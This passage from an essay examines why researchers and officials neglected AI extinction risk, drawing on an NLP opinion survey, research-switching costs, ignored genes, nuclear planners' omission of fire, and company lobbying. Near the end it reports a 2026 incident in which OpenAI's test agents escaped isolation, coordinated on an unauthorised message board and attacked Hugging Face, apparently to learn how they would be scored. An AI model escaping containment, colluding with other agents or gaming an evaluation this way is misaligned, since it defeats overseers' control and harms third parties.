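A researcher's guess about what her colleagues think can affect what she studies as well as what she says. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone early in her career who avoids a topic she thinks important because she expects that the community doesn't value it and that reviewers would reject her papers. If she is wrong about the community, the field loses work it would have valued.

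In May and June 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, to find out how often researchers misjudge their colleagues' views. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of about thirty statements, then predicted what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. The team averaged the predictions, using the midpoint of each band. Comparing this average with the share who actually agreed directly tests for pluralistic ignorance.

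In a survey by Michael and colleagues, 58% of respondents agreed that understanding the possible development of AGI, including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% thought recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. Respondents' predictions of their peers' answers split in much the same way, so the survey did not show that they misjudged opinion on AGI. Michael and colleagues concluded that the community knew the subject was controversial.

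On other questions it was badly wrong.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Anonymous review justifies limits on circulating papers early | 63% | 51% |
| Text-only tests can in principle measure whether a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
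| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

The error about scaling was the largest in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of the newest and largest models may not have reflected what most researchers thought. Confidence did not predict accuracy. The few respondents who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, at 20.9 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for those who were slightly confident.

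The table also gives reason for caution about the good result on AGI. In all five rows, the average prediction lies between 47% and 51%, although the true figures run from 17% to 67%. People who had no idea what their colleagues thought would produce similar averages if they chose the middle band or scattered their guesses evenly. Their average would then be close to the true figure on any question where opinion was split roughly in half, as it was on AGI.

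Whether the guesses were too low, however, matters more for explaining silence than whether they were well informed. If researchers typically thought that around half of their colleagues took AGI seriously, those who did so themselves had no reason to feel alone. Misjudging colleagues' views therefore explains little of the reluctance to discuss AGI in this sample.

It might still explain some of the reluctance to discuss extinction. A person can agree that AGI should be a priority because she is excited about its benefits. The survey's closest question to AGI risk was whether decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. Some of those who disagreed objected only that nuclear war was too strong a comparison. Respondents also did not have to predict how colleagues would treat someone who talked about such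 risks, which is what $q$ stands for in the inequality above. A researcher could know that most of her field thought AGI important and still expect, perhaps correctly, that reviewers would laugh at a paper on extinction.

The sample also has problems. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had published enough to belong to the target group, and they were about 5% of everyone eligible. Thirty-seven percent had heard about the survey through Twitter, where arguments about AGI were common. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. People from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents but 26% of members.

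The mid-2022 date is a more serious limit, because GPT-3 was two years old by then and, by Krueger's account, the open mockery had mostly stopped in 2016. If researchers did misjudge one another's views on AGI risk, they probably did so most around 2014, when hardly anyone in deep learning discussed it openly. Nobody surveyed them then about what they thought their colleagues believed.

### How much money it takes to change a scientist's subject

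People told Gates that switching was too much work, and economists have tried to measure how difficult switching is. Myers studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside roughly $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. He collected records of the scientists who applied for these and other NIH grants, and of what they published before and after applying.

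Myers first asked whether winning such a grant changed anyone's research. Winners probably had better proposals than losers, so he compared scientists whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years.

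He then used scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter to estimate how much money it would take to move them further from their usual work. Suppose a scientist enters a $2 million competition close to her usual work but passes up a $3 million one on a less familiar topic, although her chances of winning are about the same. Avoiding the unfamiliar topic must then be worth more to her than the extra money. Myers could estimate how much extra money would offset a given difference in topic from many such choices and a measure of how similar each topic was to each scientist's earlier papers.

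A scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to accept a 30% change in her research, a common size of change in the data. That is much more than any common type of NIH grant provides.

Myers has expressed his result differently over time, so the dollar figure should be taken loosely. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes a four-fold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. The abstract of the published article, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), gives no dollar figure but reports the same qualitative finding, that even a small change requires a substantial amount of funding.

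*Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the article, reports that scientists were more likely to apply when the NIH offered more money, but that similarity to their past work mattered far more. Being in the top percentile for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th. Even scientists whose work was closer to the topic than that of four-fifths of their colleagues were therefore unlikely to apply, and the applicants were overwhelmingly people who already worked on very similar subjects.

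High switching costs don't prove that scientists are working on the wrong things. Modern biomedical research takes long training, and it would be strange if scientists set that training aside for little money. The published abstract adds that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra expense. But Myers finds it surprising that almost no major funder pays scientists simply to change subject. Grants are for doing research and producing papers, and newcomers produce very few papers in the months they spend learning a field.

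Scientists also have reason to expect worse results after they change subjects. Research tends to have less impact the further it lies from its authors' earlier work, a pattern Hill and colleagues call the pivot penalty. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of their study, praises its data and broad applicability but suggests that it may need to pay more attention to the benefits of changing subjects. The review also suggests that changes in the timing of rewards or in what journals prefer might account for part of the pattern.

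The reviewer also questions basing the analysis on journals rather than fields. This matters for AI because research on image recognition and research on AI safety appear at many of the same conferences. A measure based on publication venues could record a move from one to the other as very short, even if the researcher had to learn a new subject. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since some people change subject because their old line of work has stopped producing results, and they might have done poorly wherever they went.

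### Why biologists ignore many genes

Genes are unusually useful for studying neglected subjects, because the list of genes is roughly fixed and biologists can test thousands in one experiment. Yet most biomedical research concerns a minority of known genes. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues tried to predict which genes researchers study, using a small set of each gene's chemical, physical and biological properties and what biologists knew about related genes in laboratory organisms.

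Researchers could accurately predict from a human gene's properties how many papers biologists had published on it, when the first one appeared, how much NIH funding it attracted, and whether anyone had developed drugs against it. Some of these properties might also reflect how much a gene matters for health. But attention probably went largely to genes that were convenient to study with the methods of the time, and then stayed on them.

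*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* argues against the idea that biologists ignore some genes because they rarely do anything interesting. Earlier work had shown that little-studied genes often turn up as hits in large experiments, meaning they may be involved in whatever the researchers were investigating. The paper found that researchers dropped these genes when they summarised and wrote up their results. Later researchers didn't return to them.

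The same thing seems to have happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers had strong reasons to study unfamiliar genes. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that researchers kept ignoring genes flagged by large experiments unless biologists had studied them more than other genes before the pandemic. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knew how important any individual gene was in COVID-19.

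An individual biologist may be sensible to avoid obscure genes. *Improving Reproducibility and Candidate Selection in Transcriptomics Using Meta-analysis* points out that following up one candidate gene can take months or years, and that choosing the wrong one can be especially damaging to the career of the person doing the work. The paper doesn't measure this, but it is plausible. Studying an obscure gene carries no stigma, but a biologist who does so may have nothing to publish when her contract ends. Some AI researchers who avoided working on extinction may likewise have feared for their careers even if the subject wasn't taboo. That wouldn't explain a fear of talking about extinction, which is what Krueger described.

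The genes also expose a weakness in the simple model of how to divide attention, where each subject's share should be proportional to its importance times its tractability, $w_i t_i$. The model treats tractability as fixed. In practice, past work on a gene leaves behind methods, materials and background knowledge that make the next study easier. Suppose tractability is proportional to the amount of past work, $h_i$. A planner who takes each year's tractability as given will then divide that year's attention so that

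$$a_i \propto w_i h_i.$$

If two genes are equally important but the first has had 90% of the past work, the planner gives it 90% of this year's attention. Its share of past work is still 90% next year, so she makes the same decision again. Each year's division looks right by the model's standard, but the imbalance persists. To correct it, the planner would have to value work on the second gene partly because it makes later work easier, and a scientist who needs results within three years has little reason to do that.

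This is the opposite of the effect discussed earlier, where past work on a risk was a reason to put new effort elsewhere. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the past work solved the easy problems or built the tools for solving hard ones.

### What carries over to AI safety

The most useful lesson from Myers for AI safety is that bringing a subject closer to researchers' existing work can do more to recruit them than offering money. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did this in 2016 with its example of a cleaning robot. The interviewees who told Gates in 2022 that they would need a specific problem were asking for the same thing. However, people recruited this way work on the nearby problem and may never move on to the distant one.

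The example of obscure genes suggests how a subject can stay small without anyone deciding that it should. In 2013, AGI risk had few established methods, few results to build on and no systems remotely like AGI to experiment with. A doctoral student choosing it would have had much the same worry as a biologist choosing an obscure gene, and would also have faced ridicule.

If researchers avoid a subject mainly because they would have to retrain, students should take it up first, because they have the least to give up. But students also depend on other people's good opinion for their next job, so if the main obstacle is fear for one's reputation, established professors should go first. The early record in machine learning fits the second explanation a little better. Russell had already written a famous textbook when he spoke out, and the signatures of Hinton and Bengio made the 2023 extinction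 statement hard to dismiss. However, journalists and campaigners seek out famous people, so the public record would feature them whoever had moved first, and Krueger was still a student when he started raising the subject of AI risk.

The comparison fails in other ways too. Myers's figures come from biomedical scientists with long specialised training, often with laboratories built around one kind of work. A machine learning researcher who changes topic can usually keep her computers, her programming skills and most of her mathematics, so the $4 million figure doesn't indicate what it would cost to get her to switch. The analogy with genes is also weak on the point that matters most to critics of neglect, which is whether the neglected subject deserved attention. Biologists have experiments that can identify ignored genes worth investigating, whatever anyone's opinion of them, but there is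 no equivalent for AGI risk. The studies of genes show only that scientists can pass over important subjects for years, not that AGI risk was one of those subjects.

The largest difference between genes and AI safety as research subjects is that AI safety became closer to work many researchers were already doing. Myers's competitions offered scientists money to take up a new subject. Once GPT-3 had made alignment commercially useful, thousands of people who already worked on language models could work on a version of it without much retraining or having to defend an embarrassing opinion. A forecast made in 2015 from Myers's figures would have badly underestimated how quickly researchers would take up alignment.

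Several obstacles to alignment research fell at about the same time, so the surge in research can't by itself show which had mattered most. The order of events helps somewhat, because if Krueger's dates are right, the mockery had mostly stopped by 2016 but interest in alignment surged only from 2020. If ridicule had been the main thing keeping people out of safety research, more researchers should have entered the field in those four years. The lack of usable problems and rewards looks like the bigger obstacle.

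Public talk of extinction became common among leading researchers only in 2023, when alignment had been a respectable and well-paid subject for some time. The effort of retraining in a new subject can't explain the delay, because signing a statement requires none. Some researchers may not have been worried until they saw GPT-4. Others had been telling Krueger privately since 2021 that they feared extinction, and fear of losing standing more plausibly explains why they waited to say so publicly.

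Commercial demand may also hold people's attention longer than a grant does. The effects of Myers's grants faded within about five years, whereas a company will keep paying for alignment work as long as its customers want models that follow instructions. It has much less reason to pay for work on failures that no customer has seen yet.

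## How organisations and commercial interests shape which risks are raised

Government agencies, like companies, tend to study the dangers that their work requires them to measure. For decades, American nuclear planners calculated how far the blast from each weapon would destroy buildings, but left out the fires it would start. Lynn Eden argued in *City on Fire* (2004) that this omission allowed planners to demand a far larger arsenal than necessary.

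### How planners left out fire

A nuclear explosion creates a wave of compressed air that crushes buildings or pushes them over, and enough heat to ignite paper, wood and furniture over a wide area. If many fires start at once, they can merge into a mass fire, or firestorm, which draws in air at hurricane speed. In *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, Burr (2004) published declassified documents on the case and summarised Eden's main example, in which a 300-kiloton bomb explodes 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. The bomb would be about 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its blast would crush the Pentagon and knock down nearby buildings, but within tens of minutes a mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles.

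Eden considers a doubling of damage a very conservative estimate of what mass fire adds to a modern nuclear weapon's effects. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, which researched weapons' effects for the Pentagon, estimated that fire damage would reach two to five times as far as blast damage. If fire reached twice as far, it would cover four times the area, so a planner who counted only blast could assign about four times as many weapons to a large city as needed. The mistake would matter much less for an underground missile silo, which a surface fire would hardly damage.

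Eden traces the omission to what she calls an organisational frame. *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* (Hughes, 2006) quotes a definition of this as an organisation's sense of what counts as a problem, how to represent it and how to solve it. The frame centred on blast began with the bombing campaigns of the Second World War. Harold Brode, a physicist who studied blast for decades before he turned to fire, notes in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that some American survey teams at Hiroshima and Nagasaki complained that fire had made blast damage harder to assess. In the early 1950s Air Force analysts gave each kind of target a vulnerability number, which helped them predict blast damage quite accurately. Civil engineers who understood how structures respond to sudden forces helped develop these methods, but no comparable experts on fire took part.

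Planners relied on numbers for blast because engineers had produced them, and this reliance led engineers to keep refining them. Before a test in Nevada in March 1953, officials made a house highly fire-resistant so they could better measure the effects of blast. Photographs of the house breaking apart became famous, but officials learned little from the test about how a real house would burn.

Nuclear planners were repeatedly warned about fire. In 1952 analysts at RAND, then the Air Force's civilian research arm, briefed officials up to President Truman on a study predicting a firestorm as far as four miles from a five-megaton explosion. In 1960, when a new joint staff drew up the first national plan for nuclear war, three senior officials objected to the staff's methods. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, wrote that many firestorms would certainly occur beyond the area of blast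 damage, and that even the ruined facilities at Hiroshima would not have met the plan's standard of destruction. George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, told President Eisenhower that the planners had used blast as their only criterion. Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, worried that this was inflating the number of weapons they requested.

Burke also saw the new staff as an Air Force attempt to take control of nuclear planning, so he had other reasons to find fault with its work. The staff concluded in June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur". By then Gates and Kistiakowsky had left office with Eisenhower.

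The issue of fire damage came up again in the early 1980s, when Brode and a colleague argued that planners could predict it about as reliably as blast damage. Brode's team developed a method for including fire damage in war plans, but Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, cancelled further research in the early 1990s. Colley called fire "gravy", saying that it made everything worse for the enemy and there was no particular need to measure it.

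That was a sensible reason for ignoring fire if planners only had to be sure of destroying a target, but a much worse one when they were deciding how many weapons to buy or estimating how many civilians would die. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) describes a briefing on the war plan at which someone asked how many people the plan would kill. The officer replied that the subject was "counter-military operations" and carried on.

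### Whether anyone could have predicted the fires

Planners may have left out fire because they couldn't calculate it. Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015) favour this explanation in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*. Planners can predict blast without knowing much about the target, but fire depends on the weather, building materials and what people keep indoors. According to Frankel and colleagues, the military tried for years to develop a reliable tool for predicting fire but failed. They argue that it had every reason to want one, because counting fire would make each weapon look more effective.

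That argument about incentives is weaker than it looks, because an air force that wants a bigger arsenal gains when planners credit each weapon with less damage, even if a commander with a fixed number of weapons would prefer the opposite. In 1957 John Morse, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study that had found smaller weapons would be enough if planners took all their effects into account. According to his letter, which Burr published, the Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy. Morse is a single witness, and he mentioned fallout, not fire. But if he was right, habit alone can't explain what the Pentagon did.

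In a hostile review of Eden's book, also titled *Whole World on Fire*, Peter Zimmerman (2005) accuses her of seeing a conspiracy. He points out that nobody had reliable calculations of mass fire until the 1980s, and attributes the rest to ordinary bureaucratic inertia. This is closer to Eden's account than he suggests, because an organisational frame is a kind of inertia and does not require a conspiracy. Brode doubts there was a conspiracy and thinks he was involved enough that he would have noticed one.

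Zimmerman says that blast destroyed a far larger area of Hiroshima than fire did, but Frankel and colleagues say that fire damage extended well beyond the damaging blast. The Cipher Brief reports that fire completely destroyed 63% of the buildings that the attack damaged or destroyed, and blast alone only 5%. Blast had presumably damaged many of the burned buildings first, but the figures are still hard to reconcile with Zimmerman's claim.

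More recent evidence partly supports the planners. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) lists conditions for a firestorm, including at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings in the area burning at once, and little wind. Hiroshima had an estimated 39 kilograms per square metre and Hamburg about 150, but one study estimated only 14 to 21 for American cities. A city below the threshold could still burn down, because large spreading fires develop more easily than firestorms. However, the National Academies consider it unlikely that every nuclear explosion would cause a mass fire, and report that models of fire spread often perform poorly.

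Uncertainty was still a poor reason to leave fire out of every calculation, because leaving it out amounts to assuming that it does no damage. If there is an even chance that fire will double the area destroyed, the expected area is one and a half times the blast area. A planner who must be certain of destroying a particular target can reasonably ignore fire that might not happen, but someone estimating deaths can't. Frankel and colleagues accept that a broad statistical estimate is possible even where precise predictions for individual targets are not.

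The two explanations also overlap. Blast was easier to predict partly because the government had paid people to study it for so long, much as biologists find it easier to study genes that others have already worked on. Brode agrees with Eden that studying fire as intensively from the start might have changed the first plans for using atomic bombs. Eden admits that she treated the physics as settled while people were still arguing about it, because Brode and another physicist, Theodore Postol, had convinced her. If the two physicists are wrong, her history would still explain why planners knew so little about fire, but it wouldn't show that the planners had underestimated the damage.

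Hughes suggests that planners may have found fire too horrible to contemplate, or feared that the public would. Eden had considered both ideas and found no sign that the military was particularly sensitive about fire.

### Issues that nobody raises

Burke and Kistiakowsky raised the issue of fire, though they lost the argument. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that powerful people can also benefit when others never raise an issue. They imagined a professor who is unhappy with his university's policy and resolves to attack it at the next faculty meeting. At the meeting he says nothing, because he is afraid of seeming disloyal or expects hardly anyone to support him. A researcher who studied only the meeting's decisions would find no disagreement. Political scientists call it a non-decision when power, or the expectation of opposition,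 keeps an issue off the agenda without any open refusal.

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson compared Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls more than a decade before Gary did. US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, while East Chicago's industry was divided among several companies.

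Crenson found little sign that US Steel had openly fought pollution controls during the years when the city of Gary did nothing. Its executives agreed that dirty air was bad but avoided taking a position, which left campaigners with no opponent to argue against. He concluded that the company's reputation for power was enough to discourage people from pressing the issue.

Political scientists who preferred to study open decisions, such as Nelson Polsby, objected that an issue can be absent for many reasons. Every city ignores thousands of possible issues. A researcher who picks one and blames a powerful company may only be showing what she thinks the city should have discussed. Residents of Gary, Indiana, may have known about the smoke but cared more about their jobs.

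Crenson answered by comparing cities. A steel city with similar smoke had put the issue on its agenda, so the problem can't have been too trivial or obscure for people in such a city to notice. He also used interviews with leaders in dozens of other American cities, and found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

This makes his explanation plausible, but Gary differed from East Chicago in other ways. Its party organisation was stronger, and party leaders may have had their own reasons for avoiding the subject. A city with one dominant employer also has more to lose if that employer cuts jobs. Residents who kept quiet because they feared job losses were responding to US Steel's power, but they may also have judged their own interests correctly.

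### AI companies as employers and funders

Eden's case suggests a problem that could arise at an AI company even if everyone there spoke freely. The company can count how often its model gives wrong answers or helps with forbidden requests. It can also test for more worrying behaviour, such as deceiving a supervisor, but nobody has an accepted way to turn the results into a probability that a future system will escape human control. Managers who use only accepted numbers to decide what to release will in effect treat that probability as zero, as the planners did with fire. The probability isn't necessarily high, and nobody has yet seen what AGI would do, whereas the planners knew that Hiroshima had burned.

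Non-decisions are also easy to imagine in AI. AI companies fund much of the research, employ many of the experts, own the computers that train the largest models, and lobby on the laws that would govern them. A doctoral student who hopes to work for one of these companies may avoid criticising it, and a legislator may not draft a bill that she expects them to defeat, even if the companies have never contacted either of them.

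Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. He didn't accuse the company of silencing him, and he thought it had acted responsibly. But his remark suggests that even one of the field's most famous researchers, who had little to fear for his career, spoke less freely as an employee. Daniel Kokotajlo faced more open pressure when he left OpenAI in 2024. He was prepared to give up millions of dollars in equity to remain free to criticise the company.

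To follow Crenson's method, a researcher would have to compare similar experts with and without ties to AI companies. The comparison would be difficult because people choose their employers. Someone who fears AGI might refuse to work for a company trying to build it, or might join in the hope of making AGI safer. Company influence also can't explain all of the field's early reluctance, since the colleagues Krueger remembers mocking the idea included university researchers.

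### Opposite accusations against the companies

Some critics say AI companies play down AGI risk to avoid regulation. Others say the companies promote talk of extinction, either to make their products seem powerful or to escape rules about the harms AI already causes.

There is good evidence that some executives have played down the risk from AI. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook met Elon Musk in 2014 to try to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought researchers, including Yann LeCun, to help. Metz writes that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. That is a commercial motive, though Zuckerberg and LeCun may also have believed that Musk was wrong.

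In December 1953, American tobacco executives decided at a meeting in New York to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, and other industries later copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have found a new strategy, which is to warn that their systems might one day end civilisation. He says these warnings make discrimination and deepfakes look minor and let the companies present themselves as the only people who can control the technology. He points out that the warnings of spring 2023 came while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. When von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement that September, she went on to praise voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

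The timing suggests a commercial motive, but OpenAI had also released GPT-4 that spring, which gave people with no commercial interest a reason to speak up. Kayser-Bril attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, but the Center for AI Safety published it. The final AI Act also imposed extra duties on the makers of the most powerful models, which is hard to explain if the aim was to escape the law. Historians know much about what tobacco executives intended because lawsuits forced their companies to release internal documents. Kayser-Bril cites no such documents from AI companies. He thinks AI executives probably noticed that the story was useful, rather than planning it at a secret meeting.

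Katja Grace answers a stronger version of the accusation in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*. She remembers the worry from 2009, before DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic existed. In 2014 the people around her mostly thought the danger was at least a decade away, and they disagreed about whether this made it futile to work on. They would be unlikely to have debated this if they had been trying to sell a product. Krueger also says the worry predates the companies, but he acknowledged in testimony to Canada's parliament that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate the danger to hype their products, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

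A company can exploit an idea it didn't invent. One of Grace's readers commented that the risk was obviously not "invented" for marketing but might still be "used" for it. Another reader observed that a warning of extinction doesn't sound self-serving, yet it implies that AI will be powerful enough to justify enormous investment. Neither the origin of the concern nor its commercial use can show whether the danger is real.

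Another reply to the marketing theory is that most heads of large technology companies have dismissed the danger. If talk of extinction were good for the whole industry, more of them should have joined in. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven in late 2023. As of late 2024, Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who had said explicitly that AI threatened human existence.

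Some founders who had warned of extinction also became more optimistic as their companies grew. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In an interview about six months after signing the 2023 extinction statement, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a long, optimistic essay about AI in October 2024, when his company was trying to raise money. An executive who thought fear attracted investors would have stressed the dangers instead.

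These examples are strong evidence against the idea that the whole industry promotes talk of extinction, but weaker evidence against the same claim about two or three companies. Nvidia can sell chips to customers who have never thought about AGI, while a young company that sells only AI has more to gain if people believe its models will soon be immensely powerful. People who expect AI to be that powerful are also more likely to found AI companies, so a founder's warning can be sincere even if it also helps the business.

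A commercial motive makes an executive's warning about a danger weaker evidence that the executive believes in it, but doesn't make the warning evidence of disbelief. Suppose 90% of executives who believed in the danger would warn about it, and 60% of those who didn't would also warn because it helped sales. A warning should then multiply the odds that the executive believes in the danger by 1.5. If only 10% of those who didn't believe in it would warn, a warning should multiply the odds by nine. In both cases the listener learns about the executive's beliefs, which may be wrong.

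### Lobbying on AI laws

A company's lobbying is often better evidence of what it wants than its executives' interviews. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was a useful test because it was mainly about catastrophic harm. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it, although a company that wanted governments to worry about catastrophes instead of present harms should have welcomed it. Their opposition suggests that they disliked binding rules even on the distant dangers they were supposedly promoting. It is still consistent with a weaker form of Kayser-Bril's claim, in which executives talk about extinction because they expect governments to ask for nothing stronger than voluntary promises.

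The lobbying of 2025 and early 2026 is also better evidence that many companies resist regulation than that they use warnings of extinction to avoid it. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, arguing that these laws could help China catch up. Later that year Marc Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI. Some companies accused of present harms still used the tobacco industry's old defence that the evidence was too weak to blame them. Kayser-Bril reports that experts for Meta and YouTube argued this in court in March 2026, in response to claims that the companies had designed addictive products.

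Anthropic often took the other side. In September 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including loss of control. In February 2026 it gave money to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Sincere worry would explain both decisions. Commercial interest might also explain them, at least in the case of SB 53, because Anthropic already published a safety policy of this kind and the law would make its largest competitors do the same.

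## Why attention jumps: the reaction in Congress in September 2026

Company influence, crowded agendas and researchers' caution usually change slowly, so they explain long neglect better than sudden interest. Until the second week of September 2026, many members of Congress paid attention to AI mainly because voters disliked the data centres it runs on. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, cite lawmakers and aides in both parties for this. A few days later, dozens of members were demanding urgent action because AI might kill everyone. The heads of the leading AI companies had publicly warned of extinction more than three years earlier, so members can't have been reacting to the idea alone.

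### Events and opportunities

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents affect the agenda of Congress. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of worse harm, affects mainly one place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Because the public learns of it so soon, insiders have no chance to settle the matter quietly first. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Birkland also found that an event has more effect when an organised group is ready to use it. Seismologists and engineers pressed for action after earthquakes, but few such groups did so after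 hurricanes.

Events matter less in John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon interviewed people in and around the federal government and concluded that problems, proposals and political circumstances develop largely separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for years before anyone has a use for it. If a problem then becomes urgent while the political mood is favourable, an advocate can present her existing proposal as the solution. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window. It closes when officials think they have dealt with the problem, when they try to act and fail, or when the public loses interest. A disaster may therefore change little if nobody has a proposal ready or the president is hostile.

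### Thresholds and cascades

People also watch one another before they speak. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before she does. Suppose 100 people might say publicly that AI could kill everyone, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, then the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 have spoken.

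Let $F(r)$ be the number of people whose threshold is $r$ or lower. If $r_t$ people have spoken at one step, the number at the next step is

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t),$$

and the process stops when $F(r) = r$. In this group $F(r) = r + 1$ for every $r$ from 0 to 99, so it can't stop before it reaches 100.

If a single threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still speaks, but nobody is willing to be second. Since $F(1) = 1$, the process stops there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, but an observer would see one eccentric and 99 people who apparently disagree with him, and would badly misjudge what the group thinks.

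The stalled group is also easy to restart. If some event persuades one more person to speak regardless of the others, even the one whose threshold was 99, two people will have spoken. Both people with threshold 2 then join, and everyone else follows. A small event can therefore have a very large effect when people's willingness to speak depends on others, as it does under the preference falsification described earlier. The model is limited because nobody can observe thresholds beforehand. Also, in the model, every speaker is equally persuasive, although a respected colleague may count for more than fifty strangers.

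In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how alarm about a risk can also grow without new information. People tend to judge a risk by how easily they can think of examples. Each public mention makes the risk easier to recall and so more believable, which leads to more mentions. Some people join in because they take others' alarm as evidence, and others do so to avoid looking callous.

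One of their cases was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical waste dump. In the late 1970s residents' fears became a national alarm. The government moved hundreds of families, and Congress passed a costly law on toxic waste in 1980. Kuran and Sunstein argued that later studies never established the serious damage to health that people had feared. A cascade can inflate a minor risk or bring out a serious one that people had been afraid to mention, and the two look much the same while the cascade is happening.

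### From the Hugging Face intrusion to the White House accord

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Its agents, AI systems that act by themselves over many steps, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems' abilities, reported the details in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

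Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. Kingdon would expect this mismatch if the sponsors had most of their proposal ready before the problem appeared.

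On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. TheWrap quotes his explanation of why they kept building it. He said many people at OpenAI, where he had also worked, hadn't fully absorbed the stakes. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed they had to build it first because nobody else would act responsibly.

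Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Hubinger thought current models posed little risk. He worried about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems improved themselves, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning it. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also supported the warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

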